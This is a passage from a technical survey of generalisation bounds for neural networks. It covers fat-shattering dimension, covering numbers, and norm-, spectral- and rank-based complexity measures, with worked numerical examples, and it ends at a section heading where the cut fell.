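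If both groups shatter the same set of points with the same levels, the whole family also shatters that set with the shared point added, at a level between the two values. The whole family therefore shatters at least twice as many sets as each group is guaranteed to shatter, so whenever the family grows by a factor of 2nb², the guaranteed number of shattered sets doubles. If the class cannot shatter more than d points, there are only about (2enb/d)^d possible sets with their levels, and the doubling must stop after about d log₂(2enb/d) rounds. This limits the size of the family, and a largest possible family of this kind is also a cover.

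The constants 50 and 1,250 in the theorem are 2 × 25 and 2 × 25², which corresponds to b = 25 levels. One logarithm comes from the number of rounds and the other from the growth factor per round. The theorem uses the dimension at γ/16 rather than γ because covering and rounding each use up part of the margin.

### Uniform convergence and metric entropy

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues used the same lemma to prove that a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 has uniform convergence if and only if fat(γ) is finite for every γ > 0. Uniform convergence here means that sample averages approach true averages for all functions in the class at once, at a rate that holds for every distribution. When the functions take only the values 0 and 1, the condition becomes finite VC dimension, which is Vapnik and Chervonenkis's result.

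To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that fat(γ) is infinite. For any sample size n, pick a γ-shattered set with far more than n points, and draw the examples uniformly from it. Some function is low at every sampled point and high at all the others, so its sample average is about 2γ below its true average, however large n is. The covering argument shows that finite dimension is also sufficient. If fat(γ) is finite, the 1990s proof shows that all the sample averages are within 24γ of the true averages for large enough n, which left a gap between 2γ and 24γ.

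Closing that gap took about three decades. Several of the later papers write γ for the full distance between high and low, which is twice the γ used here, so the figures below are converted. In 1998, Philip Long and Bartlett reduced 24γ to anything above 4γ. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, reached anything above 2γ, which is the best possible. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, removed a squared logarithm from the number of examples, but with a larger constant in front of γ.

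Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, achieved both. If fat(γ) = d, then with probability at least 1 − δ, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples bring every function's sample average within 2γ + ε of its true mean. This is the same rate as for two-valued functions with VC dimension d. They also show that this can't be improved in general, by adding an arbitrary wiggle of just under γ in either direction to a class of two-valued functions. The wiggle is too small to affect fat(γ), but it can be at its lowest on every sampled point and at its highest everywhere else, which produces an error of almost 2γ.

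In *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, Bartlett and Long (2023) correct an error in their 1998 paper. Its first theorem concerned predicting the next value of an unknown function by binary search, guessing at each step whether the value lies above a threshold. The proof used an error bound that holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the later thresholds in the search depend on the point. Their new method makes a guess for every threshold on a fine grid and adds up the answers, and it has a better error bound than the original. The flaw doesn't affect the 1996 margin theorem or the 1998 paper's covering bound in terms of fat(γ), which has its own proof.

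Fat-shattering dimension and metric entropy also bound each other, up to logarithms. If a class γ-shatters d points, it contains 2^d functions, any two of which differ by at least 2γ at one of the points. A ball of radius below γ can hold at most one of them, so the metric entropy on those points is at least d ln 2. In the other direction, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues showed that the metric entropy on n points grows no faster than ln² n when the dimension is finite at every scale, and conjectured that ln n was enough. Aiyer and colleagues confirmed this in 2026. When the dimension is finite only above some scale γ*, the entropy of some classes grows almost as fast as ln² n at radii between γ* and 2γ*.

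Alon, Hanneke and colleagues also list a 2003 bound by Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin that does not depend on n. It measures distance by the root mean square difference over the sample instead of the largest difference. At a radius of a constant times γ, the metric entropy is at most of order fat(γ) × ln(e/γ). For a ball of weights it was of order p ln(R/ε), so the fat-shattering dimension replaces the parameter count. The method still uses covers, but on sampled points and at the scale of the margin. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses this approach to bound the metric entropy of deep networks, going from Rademacher complexity to fat-shattering dimension and from there to covers.

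### Linear classifiers

This helps only if we can show that fat(γ) is small for a particular class. The proof for networks goes layer by layer, but the proof for linear functions takes only a few lines. Let h(x) = w·x, where w has length at most B and every input has length at most R. Suppose the class γ-shatters d points.

Choose any signs b₁, ..., b_d. Some weight vector w achieves the matching pattern of high and low, and another, w′, achieves the opposite one. Add up all 2d inequalities and the levels cancel, leaving

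(w − w′) · (b₁x₁ + ... + b_d x_d) ≥ 2dγ

Since w − w′ has length at most 2B, the signed sum of the points must have length at least dγ/B, whatever the signs. But if we choose the signs by tossing fair coins, the average squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most dR². Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most R√d. Combining the two gives dγ/B ≤ R√d, and so

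fat(γ) ≤ (BR/γ)²

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. With enough coordinates, perpendicular points of length R achieve it up to rounding. According to Hush and Scovel, a key motivation for Vapnik's support vector machines, which choose the linear classifier with the largest margin, was the idea that a large margin could control generalisation whatever the input dimension.

Bartlett's theorem gives a weak bound even here. With B = R = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the dimension at γ is at most 100, but the theorem uses the dimension at γ/16, where the bound is 160² = 25,600. The complexity term then needs about 10⁸ examples to fall to 0.5. With 60,000 examples it is about 11, and it is still 1.5 if the margin is close to 1, the largest possible when B = R = 1. If the inputs are images of 784 pixels, the dimension cannot exceed 784 at any scale, but with 60,000 examples and a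 margin of 0.1 the complexity term is still 2.5.

Most of this comes from the proof, not from the margin. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, trace the improvements, starting with a 1999 bound by Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor whose complexity term is a constant times √(ln² n/(γ²n)), plus a part for the confidence level. In 2002, Bartlett and Mendelson removed the logarithms by using Rademacher complexity. Replace the error by a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. The ramp has slope 1/γ, which multiplies the bound BR/√n for linear functions, and the complexity term becomes

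2BR/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

With the same margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this term falls to 0.5 at about 1,800 examples instead of 10⁸. At 60,000 examples it is 0.087, so a linear classifier with 1% of its training points below the margin has a guaranteed error rate under 10%.

Larsen and Schalburg then found the best possible dependence on the margin, the sample size and the margin share, up to a constant. If every training point has margin at least γ, and B = R = 1, the true error is at most a constant times

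ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n

For a margin of 0.1 and 60,000 examples, the part that depends on γ is about 0.012 before multiplying by the constant. In 2020, Grønlund and colleagues had already constructed distributions on which some large-margin classifier does this badly.

Doubling the weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so only the ratio γ/(BR) matters. R tends to grow with the number of coordinates. For example, an image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, can have a Euclidean norm of up to 28. If we double the image's resolution in both directions by repeating each pixel four times, R doubles, but so do the margins of the best classifier with the same B, and the bound does not change. If we instead add coordinates that contain only noise of similar size, R² grows in proportion to their number while the margins do not change. The bound on fat(γ) then grows in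 proportion to the input dimension, although the dimension does not appear in the formula.

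## Fat-shattering bounds for networks: the size of the weights instead of their number

For linear functions, the bound on fat(γ) contains the length of the weight vector and not the number of weights. A network is a weighted sum of functions that are themselves built from weighted sums, so a similar bound for networks needs a rule for passing from one layer to the next. Bartlett supplied the rule with a composition theorem. It starts from a class of base functions with outputs between −1 and 1, which contains the zero function and the negative of each of its members. Now form every weighted sum of base functions, with any number of terms, in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A. If the base class has fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ/(32A), the class of sums has

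fat(γ) ≤ c × A²d/γ²

up to logarithmic factors, for a universal constant c. In a network, the base functions are hidden units and the sum feeds a unit in the next layer. The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula. A thousand units with weights of 0.01 and a million units with weights of 0.00001 both have A = 10.

### Maurey's sampling lemma

The proof uses a lemma that Andrew Barron attributed to Bernard Maurey to replace the sum of functions with a small random sample of its terms. It therefore doesn't need to describe every weight, even when the sum has a million terms.

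Swapping a function for its negative where necessary makes all the weights positive, and giving any unused weight to the zero function makes them add up to exactly A. Dividing them by A then turns them into probabilities. Suppose we draw s functions independently with these probabilities, average them, and multiply by A. The expected result is the original sum. Each function drawn has outputs of size at most A after the multiplication, so the expected squared error of the average is at most A²/s. Some choice of s functions must do at least as well as this expectation, so their average, times A, is within A/√s of the original sum, measured by the root mean square difference over the sample points. For A = 10 and an error of 0.5, 400 functions are enough, however many units the layer has.

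We can cover the class of sums by replacing each of the s sampled functions with its nearest neighbour in a list of N functions that covers the base class. There are at most N^s combinations, so the metric entropy of the sums is at most s ln N. The combinatorial lemma behind the margin theorem limits ln N to about d, up to logarithms, and s is about A²/γ², so the metric entropy is at most about A²d/γ². This also limits the fat-shattering dimension, because a class that γ-shatters many points has a large metric entropy.

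The theorem measures the base class at a scale proportional to γ/A because multiplying the average by A also multiplies its errors by A, so the list for the base functions must be A times finer than the list for the sums. In a deep network, this refinement happens again at every layer.

### From one layer to L layers

The recursion starts with the D input coordinates, a class of D functions that cannot shatter more than log₂ D points. Suppose that the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. The activation functions must be bounded and must not change too fast, which allows sigmoids and a ReLU clipped at 1. Applying them changes the fat-shattering dimension by at most a constant factor.

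Each layer multiplies the dimension by A²/γ² and replaces γ by γ/A in the dimension of the layer below. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one layer gives A²/γ². Two layers give (A²/γ²) × A²/(γ/A)², which is A⁶/γ⁴, and three layers give A¹²/γ⁶. For L layers, Bartlett's corollary is

fat(γ) ≤ (cA)^(L(L+1)) / γ^(2L) × ln D

again up to logarithms. The number of hidden units has disappeared, and the input dimension remains only in a logarithm. If the weights of the first layer have no limit, the exponent of A falls to L(L−1) and that of 1/γ to 2(L−1), but a factor of D replaces ln D. Bartlett compares that case to a linear function of the inputs, whose VC dimension is about D. Small weights keep a sigmoid unit in the part of its range where it is nearly linear, so the whole network behaves much like a linear function.

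With three layers, c = 1 and γ = 1, the main factor is 4,096 for A = 2 and 10¹² for A = 10. If the example network uses the common Kaiming initialisation, which draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, the absolute weights into a unit with 1,000 inputs add up to about 36. Taking A = 36 gives a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸, whereas counting parameters limited the network's VC dimension to about 82 million. The margin-based figure is lower than 82 million only if A is below about 4.6, which would require weights about an eighth of their initial size.

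Bartlett offered the result as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples generalise if their weights are small. He also took it as support for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and for early stopping. The exponent L(L+1) makes the explanation hard to apply to deep networks. The constant c adds to the problem, since the three-layer figure grows by another factor of 4,096 if c is 2 instead of 1.

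### Why nobody measures the dimension directly

The formula matters partly because nobody can compute fat(γ) for a particular network. To prove that it is at least 100, one has to find 100 points, 100 levels and 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the weights, one for each way of marking the points high or low. Finding each setting is a separate training problem, and a failed search does not prove that no setting exists. Proving that fat(γ) is below 100 is harder still, because one must rule out every possible set of 100 points.

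The fat-shattering dimension is also defined for a class of networks, not for a single trained network, so someone has to choose the class first, for example all networks whose weights are no larger than the trained ones. In practice, the available numbers are therefore upper bounds from theorems, often with unspecified constants. Rademacher complexity is easier to work with because it averages over random signs, whereas shattering requires every pattern of signs. Most later bounds use Rademacher complexity or a closely related measure.

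### Passing through a layer more cheaply

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, measured the complexity of a class by how well its functions can correlate with random Gaussian noise. A weighted average of functions cannot correlate with noise better than the best function in it. A weighted sum with total weight A therefore has at most A times the complexity of the base functions, and the proof does not have to examine the base functions at a finer scale. An activation function with slope at most 1 multiplies the bound by another factor of 2. The margin γ enters only once, at the end, through a ramp of slope 1/γ.

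In Bartlett's bound on the gap, which contains the square root of the dimension, the weights contribute a factor of A^(L(L+1)/2)/γ^L. Koltchinskii and Panchenko replace this with A^L/γ, apart from a constant factor for each layer. For three layers with A = 10 and γ = 1, ignoring those constants, the factor falls from a million to a thousand. They also proved a version that uses the weights measured after training, so A doesn't have to be fixed in advance. This increases the bound by at most about a factor of 2 per layer.

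Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked which limits on the weights make the width irrelevant. One that does is a limit on each layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is also the quantity that weight decay penalises. Let P be the product of the Frobenius norms of the L layers, and R the largest length of an input. For ReLU networks of any width, the Rademacher complexity is at most

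2^(L−1) × PR/√n

Limiting the length of each unit's weight vector separately does not bound the fat-shattering dimension independently of the network's width. If m copies of a unit feed into a new unit that averages them with weights of 1/m, the output is unchanged. The averaging unit's weight vector has length only 1/√m, however, so it can be scaled up by √m without exceeding a limit of 1. Neyshabur and colleagues repeat this over several layers to shatter any number of points with arbitrarily small weights, provided the network is wide enough and has at least three layers. This scaling is not possible under Bartlett's limit on the sum of the absolute values of each unit's weights, because the m weights of 1/m already add up to 1.

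The factor 2^(L−1) comes from removing the activation functions one layer at a time. The network's best correlation with random signs is at most the norm of the last layer times the length of a signed sum of the vectors that enter it. When the Frobenius norm of the previous layer is limited, this sum is longest if all of that layer's weight is in a single unit, so the bound doesn't depend on the width. Removing the ReLU from that unit multiplies the bound by 2, because the unit could produce either a large positive or a large negative sum and both cases must be covered.

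Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way to avoid multiplying these factors. They take the exponential of λ times the correlation before removing any layers, and take the logarithm and divide by λ at the end. The factors of 2 now accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L contributes only L ln 2. With the best choice of λ, the Rademacher complexity is at most

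(√(2L ln 2) + 1) × PR/√n

For 100 layers, the factor in front falls from about 6 × 10²⁹ to 12.8. The same method applied to Bartlett's limit on absolute weights gives a term of order A^L √(L + ln D)/√n. Jiao and colleagues use a bound of this form for networks of unlimited width, where bounds based on the number of weights become infinite.

The table compares the four bounds for the example network at initialisation, with a single output, γ = 1, and images rescaled to length 1. Each hidden layer has a Frobenius norm of about 45 and the output layer about 1.4, so P is about 2,830. The figures omit logarithms and unspecified constants.

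| Bound | What it limits | Complexity term for three layers | Value at n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | absolute weights into each unit | A⁶/(γ³√n) | 9 million |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko | absolute weights into each unit | A³/(γ√n) | 190 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Frobenius norm of each layer | 4P/(γ√n) | 46 |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius norm of each layer | 3.04P/(γ√n) | 35 |

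The norms change during training, but even the smallest of these values starts out far above 1. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) expresses the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues as a capacity, which is roughly the number of examples needed to learn the class. The capacity is proportional to the product of 4‖W‖²_F over the layers, divided by γ², where ‖W‖_F is a layer's Frobenius norm. For the example network this comes to about 500 million.

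### Depth and rank inside the product

Golowich and colleagues' formula doesn't contain the width, and it contains the depth only as √L, but both can also affect the bound through P. A matrix's squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions. Its spectral norm is the largest singular value. A matrix of rank r has r nonzero singular values, so its Frobenius norm can be up to √r times its spectral norm.

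The identity matrix on 1,000 units has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 31.6. Inserting it as an extra layer after a ReLU doesn't change the function the network computes, because the layer's inputs are already non-negative, but it increases the bound by a factor of 31.6. Ten such layers multiply the bound by 10¹⁵, not counting the change in √L.

Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product is restrictive, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer already makes the bound grow as 2^L. But they also prove that the Rademacher complexity of networks with given Frobenius norms can be at least a constant times PR/√n, so the product cannot be removed and only the factor √L was open to improvement. Neyshabur and colleagues had already constructed networks that shatter a number of points nearly proportional to P. The first layer has one unit for each point, which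 switches on only for that point, and the second layer's weights are the desired labels. Extra layers with a single unit add depth without changing the output. If every layer may have norm s > 1, then P = s^L, and the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with depth.

The √L can be removed if P stays bounded as the depth grows. Let Γ be a lower limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms. If P/Γ is 10 and there are 100 layers, at least one layer's Frobenius norm must be within 2.4% of its spectral norm. That layer's weight matrix then has nearly rank 1, so its output depends on little more than a single number, and the rest of the network is approximately a function of that number. Golowich and colleagues use this to replace √(L/n) by √(ln(P/Γ)/√n), up to logarithmic factors. The new term does not depend on depth but falls more slowly with n. At 60,000 examples,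 it is smaller than √(L/n) only if the network has more than about 245 × ln(P/Γ) layers. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) keeps the 1/√n rate and replaces √L by the square root of a sum with one term per layer. If the terms shrink fast enough, the sum stays bounded at any depth.

Layers at initialisation are far from rank 1. In the example network, the second layer's Frobenius norm is about 16 times its spectral norm.

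### Spectral norms alone let the width back in

The identity layer would cost nothing in a bound that used only spectral norms. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that no such bound can hold for ReLU networks of every width. Consider networks with one hidden layer of m units. Let the spectral norm of the hidden layer be at most S, the length of the output weight vector at most b, and the length of the inputs at most R. If the inputs have enough coordinates and the margin is small enough compared with bSR, these networks can γ-shatter at least a constant times

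m × (bSR/γ)²

points. At a fixed margin, the number of examples needed in the worst case therefore grows in proportion to the width. Without the ReLU, the network would be a linear function with a weight vector of length at most bS, and the dimension would be at most (bSR/γ)² at any width.

The extra factor of m appears because a nonlinear function can give the same sign to numbers that used to cancel. An m × m matrix whose entries are random signs divided by √m has a spectral norm that stays below a constant as m grows. Replacing each entry by its absolute value, which is the sum of two ReLUs, makes every entry 1/√m and raises the spectral norm to √m, which is about 31.6 for a width of 1,000.

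Golowich and colleagues had earlier proved a related lower bound for the Rademacher complexity of networks with several outputs. But a large Rademacher complexity may only reflect a large range of outputs, which is harmless if the loss is bounded, whereas a large fat-shattering dimension implies that some distributions require many examples.

Limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer to F is enough to make the bound independent of width. Vardi and colleagues prove that about (bFR/γ)² examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for any activation function that has bounded slope and is zero at zero. The two results are consistent because F² can be as large as m × S². It is less clear whether fixing the input dimension reduces the number of examples needed. For inputs with D coordinates and a Frobenius limit, Vardi and colleagues construct networks that shatter about (bFR/γ)√D points,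 or mD if that is smaller. They did not prove a matching upper bound, so 784-pixel images could need well below (bFR/γ)² examples.

They also found two cases in which the spectral norm is enough. In one, the activation function is smooth and can be written as a power series. Their bound replaces SR with the value of this series at SR, using the absolute values of its coefficients. This value is of order (SR)^k for a polynomial of degree k, but it grows exponentially for a smoothed ReLU. When SR is 2, it is at most about 124 for a gently rounded ReLU and at most about 3 × 10¹⁶ for one with a bend three times sharper. The bound becomes infinite as the function approaches the true ReLU, which is consistent with the lower bound.

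The other case is weight sharing. If the hidden layer slides one small filter across the input, the number of examples needed is at most 2K(bSR/γ)², where K is the largest number of filter positions that cover any one input coordinate. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time has K = 9, whatever the size of the image. Weight sharing rules out the random matrix above, because the rows must be shifted copies of each other. If the network instead takes the largest of the filter's outputs, the bound gains a factor of ln m, which Vardi and colleagues prove is necessary.

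### Measuring from the starting point

A trained network's weights may be large mainly because the initial weights were large, so a bound could instead measure how far training moved them. For a linear function with one output, this does not worsen the bound, since moving a ball of weight vectors does not change its size. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, showed that the same does not hold for matrices. Their predictors multiply the input by any matrix within a given Frobenius distance of a starting matrix, then pass the result through a fixed function that changes no faster than its input.

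If the starting matrix is zero, the number of examples needed is finite at any width, although it is exponential in the square of the ratio of distance to margin. If the starting matrix is not zero, no finite number is enough for all widths, even when its spectral norm is very small. The proof chooses points and a starting matrix for which the output vector for each point encodes which point it is. For any labelling of the points, changing a single entry of the matrix also encodes the whole list of labels in each output vector. This requires a width exponential in the number of points. The fixed function decodes the point and the list from the vector and returns the right label. Matrices within a distance of √2 of the starting matrix can therefore shatter any number of points.

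When the fixed function is a convex loss, stochastic gradient descent still learns this class from a number of examples that does not depend on the width, even though the uniform guarantee over the class fails.

Ordinary networks apply the same function to each unit separately, which rules out this construction. For one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, Magen and Shamir proved a bound that depends on the distance from initialisation and on spectral norms, but not on the width. They left open whether the bound extends to activation functions with corners, such as the ReLU, and to deeper networks.

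Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and any activation function of bounded slope. For a network with one output, their *path norm* is the sum, over the hidden units, of the distance each unit's weight vector moves times the absolute value of its output weight. The path norm is at most the Frobenius distance of the hidden layer times the length of the output weight vector, and can be much smaller. If 10,000 units have output weights of 0.01 and only one unit moves, by a distance of 1, the path norm is 0.01 and this upper bound is 1.

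Ignoring logarithms and the confidence term, Lei and Xie's bound on the generalisation gap is the sum of a term proportional to the path norm times R/√n and a term for the hidden units' outputs before training. The width m appears explicitly only in a logarithm, whereas several earlier bounds based on the distance from initialisation contain a factor of √m. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound that matches the Frobenius form of their result up to logarithms.

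The bound was tested on two binary classification tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars (10,000 images). The hidden layers had between 64 and 262,144 units, and the input vectors had length 1. With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 at every width. None of the earlier bounds computed for comparison stayed below 1 in all settings. The widest network had about 268 million weights, roughly 20,000 for each training image.

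The value of the bound still depends somewhat on the width. With Kaiming initialisation, the term for the initial outputs is about √(2m/(Dn)) before constants. For the digit task, whose images have D = 1,024 pixels after resizing, this term is 0.003 at 64 units and 0.2 at 262,144. Lei and Xie call a bound non-vacuous if it is below 1. The stricter standard of Lotfi and colleagues would require a guaranteed error below 0.5 for two equally common classes.

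## Covering numbers that measure norms, rank or learned features

Covering a Euclidean ball of radius R in the space of p weights takes at least (R/ε)^p balls of radius ε, because their centres have to describe every weight to the same precision. The cover can be much smaller if the weights lie in a smaller set, or if two networks count as close whenever their outputs on the training data are close. Some theorists have therefore bounded the metric entropy of these smaller sets, or of the networks' outputs.

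Linear functions with weight norm at most B, on inputs of norm at most R, have fat-shattering dimension at most (BR/γ)² at scale γ. If their outputs lie between −1 and 1, Mendelson and Vershynin's 2003 result then bounds their metric entropy at scale ε by a quantity of order (BR/ε)² log(1/ε), regardless of the number of coordinates.

### A short list for one matrix

A layer of a network is a matrix, and here the construction can be made explicit. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cover the matrices with d columns and m rows whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most B. By Maurey's lemma, an average of s matrices, each with a single nonzero entry of B or −B, comes within B/√s of any such matrix in Frobenius norm. The two matrices then send any input of length at most R to outputs at most BR/√s apart.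 An error of ε needs s = (BR/ε)² terms, and each term is one of 2dm + 1 possibilities, counting the zero matrix. The metric entropy is therefore at most

(BR/ε)² × ln(2dm + 1)

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 145,000 nats, while the volume argument for a ball of radius 10 gives up to 5.3 million. Doubling both dimensions quadruples the number of weights but raises this bound by less than a tenth. The advantage disappears at small ε because 1/ε² grows much faster than ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, this bound is 14.5 million nats and the volume argument gives 7.6 million.

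Trauger and Tewari use these covers for transformers, the networks behind language models, which apply the same matrix at every position of a text. A cover built for particular inputs has to handle every position of every training text, so an earlier bound grew with the logarithm of the text's length. Trauger and Tewari's bound does not depend on the text's length, because their cover works for all input vectors of bounded norm at once. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) uses a nearly identical cover to study robust generalisation, where someone may deliberately perturb the inputs.

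### From one layer to a deep network

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this kind of cover to deep networks. They first cover a single layer's outputs on the n training inputs. These outputs are a sum with one term per weight, namely the weight multiplied by the values its input takes across the training set. Let a be the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. If the inputs have length at most R, the root mean square sizes of these terms add up to at most aR. Sampling (aR/ε)² terms in proportion to their size gives an error of at most ε, so the metric entropy is at most (aR/ε)² ln(2dm), apart from rounding.

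The quantity a can be much smaller than the sum of absolute weights. For example, if a unit has 1,000 incoming weights of 0.01, their absolute values sum to 10, but the weight vector has length about 0.32.

We compose the covers starting with the first layer, whose matrix we replace with the nearest one on its list. The second layer then receives slightly wrong inputs, so we build its list for those inputs, and we continue upwards in the same way. Each combination of earlier choices has its own list for the next layer. The number of complete networks is at most the product of the lengths of the lists, so the metric entropies of the layers add up.

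The errors add up too. An error of εᵢ in layer i grows by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i and aᵢ its sum of weight-vector lengths. The inputs to layer i have length at most R × s₁ × ... × s_{i−1}, which limits the size of its list. It remains to divide a total error of ε among the layers so that the total entropy is as small as possible. The best division allows more error in layers with a large ratio aᵢ/sᵢ, and gives

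ln N(ε) ≤ (R × s₁ × ... × s_L / ε)² × ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + ... + (a_L/s_L)^(2/3) )³ × ln(2W²)

where W is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer. If all the ratios are equal, the sum contributes a factor of L³.

Chaining matters far more here than it did for parameter counting. When the entropy grows as 1/ε², the best single cover gives a bound that falls only as n^(−1/4). Dudley's integral restores the rate 1/√n, at the cost of a logarithm of n. The result holds for all networks and all margins at once. With high probability, the true error is at most the share of training points with margin below γ, plus a term for the confidence level, plus, up to constants and logarithms,

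(R / (γ√n)) × s₁ × ... × s_L × ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + ... + (a_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

With several categories, the margin is the score of the correct category minus the highest other score. Bartlett and colleagues call the part after the first factor the *spectral complexity*. The width W now appears only in a logarithm. The number of categories does not appear separately, whereas earlier proofs that treated each category's score on its own gave bounds with an extra factor of the square root of that number.

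The bound also holds if aᵢ is measured from a reference matrix chosen before training instead of from zero. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, the natural reference is the identity matrix. With that choice, inserting an identity layer of 1,000 units leaves this expression unchanged, whereas it multiplied the bound of Golowich and colleagues by 31.6.

For the example network at initialisation, with one output, γ = 1, images of length 1 and zero as the reference, the expression is about 68, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is worse than the 35 from Golowich and colleagues, but it grows more slowly with depth. Ten more hidden layers of 1,000 units would multiply their bound by more than 10¹⁶ and this one by about 500,000.

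If the reference is the initial weights, the expression starts at zero and grows as training moves them. If every unit's weight vector moves by 0.1 and the spectral norms stay the same, the expression is already about 4.8. In a network twice as wide, the same movement per unit would double the sums aᵢ for the hidden layers, so the value can grow with width even though width appears in the formula only inside a logarithm. Bartlett and colleagues also show that a PAC-Bayesian version of the bound, which contains √W explicitly, follows from theirs and is never better by more than logarithmic factors.

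They prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that is proportional to the product of the spectral norms, so no bound for this whole class can avoid the product. The lower bound does not contain the sum of ratios. However, Vardi and colleagues showed that spectral norms alone cannot give a width-independent bound for ReLU networks, so such a bound needs some factor like the sum of ratios.

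Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare training runs, not to certify an error rate. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels and closely followed the difference between test and training error. It kept growing after that difference had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

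Raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Larger weights alone produce larger margins, as in linear classifiers, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives this as the reason for the division. Judged by normalised margins, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 categories, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins. These comparisons suggest that the bound reflects the difficulty of the task, but the theory does not explain why training finds networks with large normalised margins.

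### Counting only the rank

The product of spectral norms is still a problem in norm-based bounds for deep networks, whereas parameter-counting bounds contain it only inside a logarithm. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) combines the two approaches using the singular values of each weight matrix. A matrix with m rows, d columns and rank r can be written with about r(m + d) numbers instead of md. Trained weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank, but many have a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones.

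The *Schatten quasi-norm* with index p measures this. Its p-th power is the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values. At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank. For a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.01, the sum is 10.1 for p = 2, 19.9 for p = 1, 109 for p = 0.5 and 1,000 for p = 0.

The proof splits each matrix at a threshold τ. Singular values above τ form a matrix of low rank, and the proof covers it by counting parameters. The rest form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based cover handles it cheaply. With τ = 0.1 in the example, the first part has rank 10 and takes about 20,000 numbers if the matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, compared with a million weights. The second part has a squared Frobenius norm of only 0.099. A higher threshold lowers the rank of the first part but raises the norm of the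 second. Choosing the best τ for inputs of length at most R gives a metric entropy of order

(m + d) × (MR/ε)^(2p/(p+2))

up to logarithms, where M is the Schatten quasi-norm.

Ledent and colleagues then compose the layers much as Bartlett and colleagues did. The product of spectral norms enters the required number of examples with the exponent 2p/(p+2), which is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 2, whereas the 2017 bound squares the product. A small p therefore reduces the effect of the product but increases the contribution from the tail of small singular values. The bound holds simultaneously for every choice of p in every layer, so the best values can be chosen after training. A variant replaces the norms of the earlier layers with the largest activations measured on the training data, which are usually much smaller than the product of norms suggests.

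When p is 0 in every layer and the matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed is of order

W × r × L²

up to logarithms, compared with W²L² for counting every weight. If every matrix in the example network had rank 10, the weights would count as about 48,000 parameters instead of 1.8 million. The quantity √(pL/n) would fall from 9.5 to about 1.5, which is still above 1 before constants and logarithms. *On Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers* (2024) derives related rank-dependent covers for the matrices in transformers.

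Training with weight decay gives a reason to expect low-rank weights. In a network without activation functions, the L weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, and keeping the sum of their squared entries small is equivalent to keeping the product's Schatten sum small with p = 2/L. For two layers this is the sum of the singular values, and for twenty it is close to a count of the nonzero ones. Research on networks with activation functions mostly finds that the activations have low rank, but the weights need not. If the inputs to a layer lie in r directions, some matrix of rank r gives the same outputs on them, but the trained matrix may act in any way on the other directions. Ledent and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their bounds, and acknowledge that the bounds are vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation.

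### The prior mass around one trained network

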